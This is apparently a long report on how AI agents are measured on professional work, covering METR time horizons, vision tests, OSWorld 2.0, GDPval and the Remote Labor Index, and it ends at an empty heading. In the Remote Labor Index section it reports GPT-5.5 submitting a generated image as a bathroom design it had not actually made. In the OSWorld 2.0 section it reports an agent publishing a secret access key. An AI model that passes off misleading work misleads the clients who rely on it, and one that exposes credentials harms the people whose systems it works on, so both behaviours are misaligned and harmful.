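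On 20 November 2026, METR published a major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title includes the words "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some capabilities are still growing exponentially. But the models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgment. When asked to design new AI tests for METR's researchers, they produced none that the staff considered useful, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Longer tasks can improve measurement at the top of METR's scale, but many of the longest assignments at work consist largely of judgment, which a time horizon for software tasks does not measure.

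### Where the time horizon breaks down

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons are growing is more certain than its estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human times were systematically too long or too short by as much as individual people differ. One likely source of error is that METR counts only the people who finished a task. If three people complete a task in four hours and two give up after eight, METR records four hours, although a typical person would need longer. Allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

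METR's estimates may also err in the opposite direction, because its contractors start each task without knowing the project, as a new employee or freelancer would. METR thinks its times are probably too long for someone who already knows the project. A model with a two-hour horizon may therefore be able to do only what an experienced employee does in much less than two hours.

A constant doubling time doesn't imply constant progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumed. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30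 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

The Center for AI Safety found a more serious problem with the method in July 2026, when it tried to calculate time horizons for the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly, rather than falling, as the time a human would need increased. The models could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do fairly quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours.

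This leaves no horizon to measure. If an agent succeeds on about 16% of projects whatever their length, as the best one did that month, its curve never reaches 50%. If the success rate rises with length, the curve may reach 50%, but the agent would usually succeed on projects longer than that, whereas a horizon is the length above which it usually fails. The organisation concluded that the method fits its data poorly and kept the overall success rate as its main measure.

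The freelance projects mix very different trades, so longer projects could be harder within each trade even if the trend line for all of them combined is flat. The Center for AI Safety itself accepts that longer coding tasks are harder for AI. But human time doesn't work as a common scale of difficulty across all kinds of work. METR expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model could have a horizon of 12 hours in software and a few minutes in some other occupation.

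Even within AI research, the kind of task can matter more than its length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take its researchers two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success varied more widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring the training of a model to 25% for writing some of the software that runs models for users. METR had put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 3.6 hours. More than a year later, OpenAI's agents still completed just under half of real tasks of about that length. The two sets of tasks aren't the same, but this is the direction of difference one would expect if real work is messier than METR's tasks.

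In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the energy entrepreneur Ramez Naam treats this as proof that the famous charts are badly misleading. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that METR's tasks tell us almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He notes that none of the tasks involve other agents and that few punish mistakes or require careful use of scarce resources. METR had listed these weaknesses itself, and it says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong. A horizon that grows from minutes to about 12 hours in three years is good evidence that agents have become much better at self-contained software work, which some people are paid to do, but it doesn't show what share of anyone's job an agent could do.

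### Succeeding every time

A 50% horizon doesn't show which tasks an agent does reliably. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

One way to express this is the *k*-out-of-*k* rate, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts. If its chance on a particular task is *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of *k* successes in a row is *pᵏ*. The rate for the whole test is the average of *pᵏ* over the tasks. Companies more often publish a kinder figure, the share of tasks on which at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Three agents with the same average of 50% can look completely different on these measures:

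| Agent | Six successes out of six | At least one success in six |
|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance on every task | 1.6% | 98% |
| Always succeeds on half, never on the rest | 50% | 50% |
| Always succeeds on a third, never on a third, has a 50% chance on the rest | 34% | 66% |

The last row is roughly GPT-5's pattern. A more recent result comes from SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in a single attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol had had the same 55.9% chance on every task, it would have solved about 96% of them within four attempts. It actually failed about 31% of the tasks on all four attempts, which means that much of its failure was not due to bad luck and retrying would not have helped.

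OpenAI did not give the four-out-of-four rate, but its other figures limit what that rate can be. If the single-attempt score is an average over the same four attempts, Astra fails 48 out of 400 attempts at 100 tasks. About three of those failures are on tasks it never solves, and the other 45 are on tasks it solves at least once. If each of the 45 falls on a different task, about 54 tasks have no failures. If they fall three to a task, about 84 tasks have none. Astra's four-out-of-four rate is therefore between about 54% and 84%, and the same calculation puts Sol's between 17% and 52%. This rate matters to anyone who needs the job done properly every week, whereas a hacker needs only one attempt to work and would care more about the 99.2% of tasks that Astra solves at least once.

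A handful of attempts can't establish that an agent is dependable. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task has a 53% chance of succeeding six times in a row, so GPT-5 may fail one time in ten on some of the tasks it completed on every attempt. Showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts without a failure, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Repeating an identical task also tests only the randomness in the agent. The merchant's invoices all differ, and an agent that never fails on one supplier's layout may fail on another's. The merchant would learn more from running the agent on a few hundred of last year's invoices, for which the accounts already contain most of the right answers.

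## Tests of vision: documents, screens, space and physical action

Many of the merchant's old invoices are scans, so running an agent on them would also test how well it reads images. Much skilled work depends on vision, such as reading plans, finding the right menu in unfamiliar software, and judging from a photograph whether hail has damaged a roof.

### How a model reads an image

A language model processes text as short pieces called tokens, each represented as a list of numbers. To add an image, the software cuts it into small square patches, and a part of the model called the encoder turns each patch into the same kind of list. The model then processes these image tokens together with the words of the question.

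Shrinking an image can remove detail before the model processes it. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch is 3,508 pixels high, and a digit 2 mm high takes up about 24 of them. If the software shrinks the page to 1,000 pixels high and cuts it into patches of 28 by 28 pixels, the digit is only about 7 pixels high, and a 3 looks much like an 8. Each token then represents a square of paper more than 8 mm wide, which may hold part of a price and part of the line below. Models differ in how far they shrink an image, and an agent that can crop and enlarge the page recovers some of the detail.

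Spatial relations are also hard because, although each token carries its position, the model has to work out from many tokens that a price belongs to one row of a table rather than the next. Much of the training data is captioned images, and captions rarely include exactly where things are. *BabyVision* (2026), a test of visual skills that people develop before they learn to talk, attributes errors to a related bottleneck, in which models compress the image into language and lose whatever is hard to describe. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because it is inferred from wrong answers.

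### Things that people find easy

The 2024 paper *Vision language models are blind* showed that the best models of the time often couldn't tell whether two circles overlapped or count how many times two lines crossed. In January 2026, the best model on the *BabyVision* test, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, scored 49.7%, compared with 94.1% for people.

Models have improved quickly since then, but unevenly. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 questions about images. They kept a question only if three people, answering independently, all got it right. In November they published results for eight models, none from Anthropic or Google. A question counted as solved if the model got it right at least once in three attempts.

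| Skill | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 10.7% | 27.5% | 22.9% |
| Recognising the content of a text | 16.8% | 45.3% | 42.3% |
| Judging orientation and point of view | 23.1% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Reading charts | 55.8% | 78.7% | 67.4% |
| Recognising mirrored patterns | 50.0% | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Following a line | 28.0% | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| All questions | 37.2% | 65.6% | 63.9% |

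GPT-6 Astra now follows lines fairly well, a task similar to one that earlier models failed. Every score in the line-following row is a multiple of 4%, so there were probably only 25 such questions. Models have also become good at finding things on a screen. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model has to point to the right spot in a screenshot of professional software, OpenAI reports 92.7% for Astra and 76.9% for Sol.

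Counting is still bad. One image contains 106 rings of the same colour, and Astra's three answers were 56, 78 and 121.

Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered easily, so the overall score of 65.6% doesn't mean that Astra misreads a third of what it is given. But the scoring is generous, because it counts a question as solved if Astra gets it right in at least one of three attempts. If Astra solved each of those questions only once, its average for a single attempt would be about 22%. An employer who gets three different totals for the rings would have to count them to know which is right.

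Another of their examples matters more for office work. Astra read the misspelled word "cirto" in a cartoon speech bubble as "Grito", Spanish for "shout", on all three attempts, and three other leading models made the same mistake. A clerk at the merchant may have to catch a fraudulent invoice on which the supplier's name is wrong by one letter. A model that substitutes a likelier name for the one on the page would approve the payment.

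This habit can also raise test scores, since a model that always reads "Grito" will be right about most cartoons. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy can overstate how well a model perceives detail, because rough visual cues or familiar language patterns are sometimes enough to get the right answer.

### Professional documents

Work documents require these skills as well as ordinary reading. GDP.pdf, a test from Surge AI, has 100 tasks in ten fields. Physicians, lawyers, insurance adjusters and other professionals based the tasks on their own work and graded the answers. Surge AI sells data to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in showing where models fail. The test includes only questions that at least two frontier models had failed.

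Independent scores roughly agree with those from the test's maker, Surge AI. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every criterion on 31% of attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol on 27%. Surge AI's own ranking, *GDP.pdf*, lists them at 34.2% and 30.7%. By late November the best result in Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* was 33.4%, from Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The independent runs use the same questions as Surge AI, which were chosen for their difficulty, so the 31% does not estimate the share of ordinary documents that a model handles properly.

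The scoring is also strict. In one task about a group of inherited disorders, Gemini 3.5 Flash met 10 of 11 criteria and failed because it listed one condition as a separate subtype. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of 11 criteria would meet all of them only 31% of the time. A low full-pass rate can therefore come from answers that are mostly right.

Some of the errors are serious, though. Surge AI describes a claims handler who must decide from photographs of a roof and a map of a hailstorm's track whether there was hail damage and whether that storm caused it. The models placed the house inside the hail zone, although the map showed it outside. They also missed hail damage and bird droppings visible in the photographs, then confidently stated their conclusions in a neat table. Either mistake, about the location or the damage, could lead an insurer to pay or refuse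 the claim wrongly. To catch them, a supervisor would have to look at the map and photographs again, which is most of the handler's job, so paying for that check would use up much of the saving.

Better perception alone doesn't seem to fix models' errors on documents. Astra beat Sol by 28 points on the questions that people find easy but by only four on GDP.pdf. Models misalign tables, misread charts and miscount symbols on floor plans. They also skip footnotes and overlook amendments that replace earlier text, and sharper images would not help with those two errors.

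People also search documents more efficiently. Snowflake's *Accuracy at What Cost?* compared people with agents at finding answers in a collection of documents. People solved about 50% of the questions with their first query, while the best agent, using the older Gemini 3 Pro, solved roughly 12%. With up to nine rounds of searching, agents reached the same final accuracy as people, about 82%. If the extra searches are cheap, an employer may not mind them, since the agent's work can still replace a person's time.

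### Using software by sight

Agents that work from screenshots now do well on short tasks. Tasks in the original OSWorld test take a person about two minutes. In August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on a checked version of the test.

Longer tasks are much harder for the models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong and its collaborators, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, which resembles the merchant's invoices, the agent has to submit an expense claim in an old-fashioned web portal, following a policy document. It must match receipts in a mailbox to charges in a bank account and find the employee's details in an earlier report. A new email may change the task halfway through, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The tasks are realistic,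 but the research team's annotators invented about 90% of them, after learning the software from tutorials and manuals.

A program runs about 27 checks on the result of each task. A task is fully completed only if it passes every check, while the partial score also gives credit for unfinished work. In June 2026 the best agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%, which means it earned about 43% of the marks on the tasks it didn't finish. But a person who takes over a half-completed expense claim must first find out what the agent has already entered.

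Agents did worse on longer tasks here, unlike on the freelance projects. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, and none that take over 163 minutes. The agents failed mainly because they forgot constraints, missed new messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work, rather than because they clicked in the wrong place. They spent less than 7% of their effort on recovering from mistakes. GPT-5.5 also did much of its work through code and files instead of the screen. Some agents caused harm. One uploaded a project correctly but published a secret access key with it.

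On its launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0. The corresponding figure from June, less than three months earlier, is 54.8%, not 20.6%. Even that comparison is loose, because OpenAI used a later version of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access.

Full-completion scores have risen too, but sources differ on how much. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped with the benchmark, runs an *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. In late November it listed Claude Opus 5 twice at the model's highest setting, at 44.3% and 31.4%, with no explanation for the difference. Steel.dev, which compiles published results, warns that the benchmark's June and August versions differ in tasks and grading.

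| Model | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower listing | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher listing | not stated | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading | 41.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI, offline tasks only | not published | 72.6% |

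Judging by the other rows, Astra probably completes between 30% and 45% of the tasks in full. Even the lower listing for Opus 5 is one and a half times the best result in June, so models are improving, but most of these workflows still end with something wrong or missing.

Price may affect an employer's decision as much as ability does. Claude Opus 4.8 cost about $72 per task in June, or roughly $350 for each task it completed. That would pay a person almost $220 an hour for 1.6 hours of work, and it doesn't include the cost of checking the result. According to Steel.dev, Simular reports that its own agent fully completed 28.25% of tasks at $15.70 per attempt, which is about $56 per completed task, or $35 an hour. An employer could afford many failures at that price, but Simular helped create the benchmark and ran this test itself, so the figures need independent confirmation.

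### Robots outside demonstrations

Developers use vision-language-action models to control robots. According to Physics World, they usually start with a vision-language model and train it further on examples of a task, so that it turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers hope the robot can also do tasks it wasn't trained on. One difficulty is getting enough suitable data.

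Robots can learn particular chores well. The roboticist Benjie Holson devised a set of household challenges for them, and they beat it within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Holson had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force, but Physical Intelligence's robots did both using only cameras. However, a person first steers the robot through each task by remote control hundreds of times, so its success is little evidence of how it would do in an unfamiliar kitchen.

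Results are far worse for household work in general, as the title of Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* indicates. Ticong also cites a Stanford report which found that companies mostly describe future deliveries and intended uses instead of publishing verified operating data. Employers would need those data to know how fast the robots work and how often a person has to step in.

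These two numbers largely determine whether a robot saves any paid time. Suppose each robot needs two minutes of help in every ten and does nothing useful during those two minutes. One attendant can then serve five robots. If the robots work at a third of a person's speed the rest of the time, the five together do the work of about 1.3 people. The firm still has to pay the attendant, so buying five robots saves it the work of only about a third of a person.

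Researchers are building tests that are harder to prepare for. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates robot models in simulated scenes that are excluded entirely from the training data. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis released an early version of a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model practises a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Simulation makes such tests cheap and repeatable, but it can't show how often a real robot would need human help.

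General models that reason well can still lack physical skill. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly. They can complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervise a controller already trained for movement, and newer models are substantially better at this. The number of robots in factories is not evidence that general models have physical skill, because the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a human operator, as Epoch AI points out.

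### Trades that the tests leave out

None of these tests covers a skilled manual trade. GDP.pdf and OSWorld 2.0 consist of work on a computer. GDPval tests finished work from 44 occupations, which Epoch AI describes as "predominantly digital". The robot tests involve chores and fairly simple industrial tasks. The tests omit the work of electricians, plumbers, carpenters, welders and mechanics, as well as the hands-on part of nursing, dentistry and surgery.

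An electrician looking for a fault in an old house may have to move a wardrobe and open a junction box, and may then find that the wire colours don't match any standard. She makes sure the circuit is dead before touching it, and she can feel whether a terminal is tight. A mistake can start a fire months later. Because each house is different, hundreds of demonstrations in one would not prepare a robot for the next.

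A phone with a vision-language model may affect these trades sooner than robots, by guiding someone with less training through the job. More people could then do the job, which by Gans's reasoning would lower pay. But they would have to trust the model to tell one cable from another, and may not know enough to notice when it is wrong.

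## Finished work judged by experts: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

People who know a trade are more likely to notice when a model's work is wrong. Two well-known tests have people compare an AI's deliverable, the file or files a client or manager asked for, with one a professional made for the same job. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released in December 2025, did at least as well as the professional in about 74% of comparisons on GDPval, OpenAI's own test. But a standard version of GPT-5.2 did so on only 2.5% of projects in the Remote Labor Index, according to the official ranking, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

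### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), named after gross domestic product, tests models on work from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Experienced professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average. Other experts from the same occupation compare the model's deliverable with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

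The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the experts rate the model's deliverable at least as good as the professional's. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored about 12%. When OpenAI published the test in September 2025, GPT-5 scored about 39% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with about 48%. GPT-5.2 Pro later reached 74%, and in the spring of 2026 OpenAI reported about 83% for GPT-5.4 and 85% for GPT-5.5.

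The 74% rate compares the model's work with a professional's, and doesn't measure how much of it is good enough to use. A professional compared with an equally good colleague would score about 50% if there were no ties, and more if there were. An expert can also prefer the better of two poor reports. The rate doesn't show how bad the losses are either, because a slightly dull set of slides that loses counts the same as a losing contract without its liability clause.

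Some published GDPval results can't be used to compare models with people. In Artificial Analysis's version, an AI judge compares the deliverables of two models, and the outcomes are converted into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another has 10 to 1 odds of beating it. But the comparisons don't include professionals' work, so the ratings measure only how far apart the models are. The ranking could look the same whether all the models produced unusable work or excellent work. The Remote Labor Index also has Elo ratings, but it includes the professionals' work and sets their rating at 1,000. In October 2025 the best agent was rated 509, which corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1 against it beating the professionals' work.

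### What GDPval implies about cost

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated what an employer would save. A professional took 404 minutes per task on average, at a cost of $361. GPT-5 took under five minutes and cost less than a dollar, making it about 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper. But someone has to review the result, which took 109 minutes and cost $86.

The saving is much smaller once the estimate includes reviewing the model's work and dealing with its failures. If a professional redoes every task that GPT-5 fails, the work becomes 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper. If GPT-5 instead retries each task until its work passes, the work becomes 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper. With GPT-4o, both approaches cost more than using no AI.

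At a success rate of 74%, with the same review cost and a professional redoing the failures, the average cost falls from $361 to about $181. At 85% it is about $141, most of it for the review, so employers using a model that good would gain more from faster checking than from a higher success rate. Even a model that never failed would cost about $87 a task, nearly all of it for the reviewer's time. Like the cost formula for a single task, these estimates assume that the reviewer catches every failure.

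### Real freelance projects

Mazeika and colleagues built the Remote Labor Index from work that professionals had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers through the online marketplace Upwork, collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each project includes a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects were very large, including one that cost $22,500. The freelancers supplied these figures themselves.

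Three trained evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the professional's. They decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work and whether it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look amateurish. Evaluators allow the AI the same minor flaws as the professional, and they can stop as soon as they find a flaw that makes the work unusable. Evaluations took 11.4 minutes on average.

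The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable. Almost everything failed when the test came out, and two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The team's own checks are better evidence. Team members reviewed every deliverable the evaluators had accepted, to remove false successes. Two of them also rejudged 50 random cases and found none that the evaluators had wrongly failed. But 50 cases can only rule out an error rate above 5.8%, so the true automation rate in 2025 could have been two or three times the published one, which would still have been low.

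The best agent at the time, Manus, completed six of the projects (2.5%). These were cheaper than average, worth a total of $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

### A bathroom that existed only as a picture

The floor plan drawn from a scanned land-registry plan was part of a larger project. The client wanted three designs for a bathroom and six furniture layouts for the rest of the apartment. The deliverables included realistic images of each bathroom design from several angles, the 3D model used to make them, a clean floor plan, and plans for lighting, electrical outlets and toilet installation.

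GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive image of the bathroom, but the Center for AI Safety found that it had made the image with an image generator, and that the 3D model it delivered was misshapen and had no surface materials. The image therefore showed a room that had not been designed, and a builder could not have taken measurements from it. Claude Fable 5 made a more accurate floor plan and a more detailed model, but its work still wasn't good enough for a client to accept as finished.

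Fable 5 came closer to professional quality when asked to redesign an engagement ring for a marquise-cut stone, which is narrow with a point at each end. The new ring looked far better than earlier AI attempts, but on inspection, the prongs that hold the stone had a crude rounded design that a professional would not have delivered.

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems in roughly 400 evaluations of the 2025 agents. One deliverable could have several.

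| Problem | Share of deliverables | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | A video of 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that changes appearance between views |

A careful freelancer would catch an empty file or an eight-second video before sending it, so some of these failures came from not checking rather than from a lack of skill. The agents did best at creating sound effects, logos, advertisements, reports, and code for interactive charts, and at separating a singer's voice from the music.

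### From six projects to 99

The best score has risen quickly since then.

| When | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Sources give two success rates for Fable 5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports 16.1%, which corresponds to 35 successes out of 218 projects. This rate doesn't cover all 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators had judged the rest. Scale Labs lists 15.80%, which matches 38 successes out of all 240, so 15.8% is the figure to use.

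The November score comes from comparisons that Anthropic published with Fable 5.2. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) also cites them for Claude Opus 5.5's score of about 21.3%, one project ahead of GPT-6 Astra. If the projects were a random sample of similar work, Fable 5.2's score would have a margin of error of about six points, so its lead over both is too large to be luck. Hinchcliffe notes that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months but warns against projecting this to 2030. The score could double only once more before passing 80%.

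Some of the rise by July came from better elicitation. In 2025 the computer-use agents had one hour per project by default, and no agent could spend more than $30. The average deliverable cost $2.34. The agents were also poor at operating a screen. GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects by typing commands, but only 0.8% when it could use a mouse and keyboard like a person. The July set-up included professional software and a second agent acting as a critic. It allowed 24 hours and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. The Center for AI Safety published no run of an older model in the new set-up, so its results don't show how much of the jump from 4.17% to 15.8% was due to the models. But Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Claude Opus 4.8 in a similar set-up, which suggests that the model mattered a good deal.

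Larger budgets also reduce the savings from using agents. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, well above the professionals' average price. With a 41.3% acceptance rate and the same spending, the figure would be about $363. Actual spending was probably lower, since the Center for AI Safety chose limits that most projects would not reach. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) also announces a lower price per token than for Fable 5.1. But $363 is still more than the median project costs, and it doesn't include the cost of checking the work.

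Mazeika and colleagues use their own measure of savings, called autoflation. It measures how much the total price of all the projects would fall if a buyer used AI wherever it succeeds for less than the professional charged. The measure leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of checking, so it applies only to a buyer who knows in advance which projects the AI can do.

### The AI judge that was too generous

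Judging by hand is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to automate it. It built a judging agent that inspects both deliverables in professional software and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team set the judge's passing threshold so that its overall result for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' result. Then it ran the judge on two newer models.

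| Agent | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, combined | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still put the models in nearly the right order, but it overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Opus 4.8 more than twofold. According to the Center for AI Safety, this happened because judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. To discover that GPT-5.5's bathroom was fake, a judge has to open the 3D project and view it from several sides, and agents are still bad at using such software.

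The critic in the new set-up may have made this worse, because most deliverables that reach the judge have already passed one AI's check. Their remaining errors are probably ones an AI doesn't detect. If so, a firm that has one agent check another's work will have the same problem, and its records will overstate the quality of its products.

OpenAI had a milder version of the problem with GDPval. Its automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, and OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for expert graders. Documents and spreadsheets are easier for a model to inspect than a 3D project. An AI judge may therefore be adequate for ranking models, which is how Artificial Analysis uses one, but people need to check any claim that an agent does acceptable professional work.

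### Why the two tests disagree

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as a professional in about 85% of comparisons on GDPval but on only 6.25% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Length probably explains little of this gap. The Index's freelance projects take about four times as long on average as GDPval's tasks, but agents on the Index succeed about as often on long projects as on short ones.

The kind of file seems to matter much more. GDPval consists mostly of office documents, and models are good at text. The freelance projects require video, music, 3D models and technical drawings, so an agent has to operate specialised software and then see or hear whether the result is right. Mazeika and colleagues say many failures occurred because agents couldn't check such work and fix it, especially in architecture and game development.

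The choice of projects widens the gap. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing because models could already do many of those jobs. They also left out most legal work to protect private information, and mobile and desktop apps because evaluators had to be able to view everything in a web browser. Only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories remain. They present the Index as close to the real freelance market, but they compare counts of categories rather than jobs, and they acknowledge that actual jobs are more concentrated in software. Agents might therefore do better on a random sample of Upwork jobs than on the Index.

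The freelance projects are also more complicated. A GDPval task usually ends in one or a few files, while the bathroom project needs dozens that all show the same apartment, and one unusable part can ruin the rest. GDPval requires that an expert like the model's work at least as much as the professional's, but the Index also requires that the client be willing to accept it.

Poor elicitation was a reasonable explanation for the gap in 2025, when agents on the Index had little time and clumsy tools. It is less convincing now, because GPT-5.5 scored 6.25% even with the much better July set-up. The later rise to 41.3% suggests that agents are overcoming some of the difficulty with media and design files, so the Index may not give a more pessimistic picture than GDPval for much longer.

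### Work that neither test includes

Epoch AI reviewed both tests in February 2026 and pointed out shared limits. The model gets one prompt, no conversation with the client or a manager, and no information about the company beyond the files provided. In the 2025 runs of the Index, the instructions included "Do not ask any questions." The freelancers who did the original work could ask questions, so some of the apparent skill in their deliverables may come from what clients told them.

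However, the tests don't require the model to find out what the client wants. Mazeika and colleagues kept only projects whose brief and files contained everything necessary. In ordinary work, somebody has to produce that brief. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context from GDPval tasks, which suggests that a complete brief matters.

Tests such as APEX-Agents supply more of a company's files, and Epoch AI has tried models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) used tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the model had to gather the context itself. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, with an average of 65% of the marks. This is progress since February, when an earlier model failed every task that one of Epoch AI's researchers gave it from his own job. But a model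 can get 65% of the marks without doing 65% of the tasks properly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

The Remote Labor Index largely measures whether AI can produce content to a professional standard, so its results need especially careful interpretation when applied to other kinds of work. Its biggest categories include video, graphic design, audio, game development, architecture and computer-aided design, and much of this work is content production. Floor plans, data analysis and contract law are exceptions, but the official ranking doesn't give separate automation rates for them.

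Nearly everything done by a case manager who helps injured employees return to work involves the conversations, teamwork or slow results that the Remote Labor Index leaves out. She chases a surgeon for a report, persuades an employer to offer lighter duties, and discovers that a client has stopped going to physiotherapy because the bus no longer runs. She may handle 40 such cases for months at a time. An agent could make excellent animated films and be bad at her job, or the reverse. GDPval comes a little closer because its occupations include social workers and nurses, but it tests documents they might write rather than what they do with the people in their care.

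### What a perfect score would mean

An automation rate of 100% would be strong evidence that a client with a complete brief no longer needs a freelancer for self-contained projects like these. But 240 successes are too few to rule out a failure rate of about 1%. The client would also need to know what the agent costs and who pays for its mistakes.

On GDPval, a perfect score would mean that experts never preferred the professional's version. A model could do every task well enough for an employer to use and still score below 100%, because experts would sometimes prefer the professional's style.

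Mazeika and colleagues think that very high scores on the Index would also have implications for future jobs. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living, but couldn't do the jobs those people took next. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having merely learned the test, would probably have general skills and could take on new jobs as they appeared. This is plausible for an AI that really can do all remote work, but Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 100% on the Index and still be worse than people at the kinds of work the Index leaves out. In the bathroom project, for example, the client had already chosen a wall-hung toilet and where to put it. An interior designer's job also includes helping two owners who disagree about such choices, and an agent could get a perfect score without ever doing that.

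## Long professional workflows graded by rubric or script

In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, experts compare finished files. This is slow, and a vote for the professional's version doesn't show what the agent got wrong. Several newer tests grade work against requirements set in advance. Experts write a rubric, a list of criteria that the work either meets or doesn't, or programmers write a script that checks the files. As in OSWorld 2.0, the full-pass rate counts only tasks on which an agent meets every requirement, while the mean score also gives partial credit.

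### Short requests and full folders

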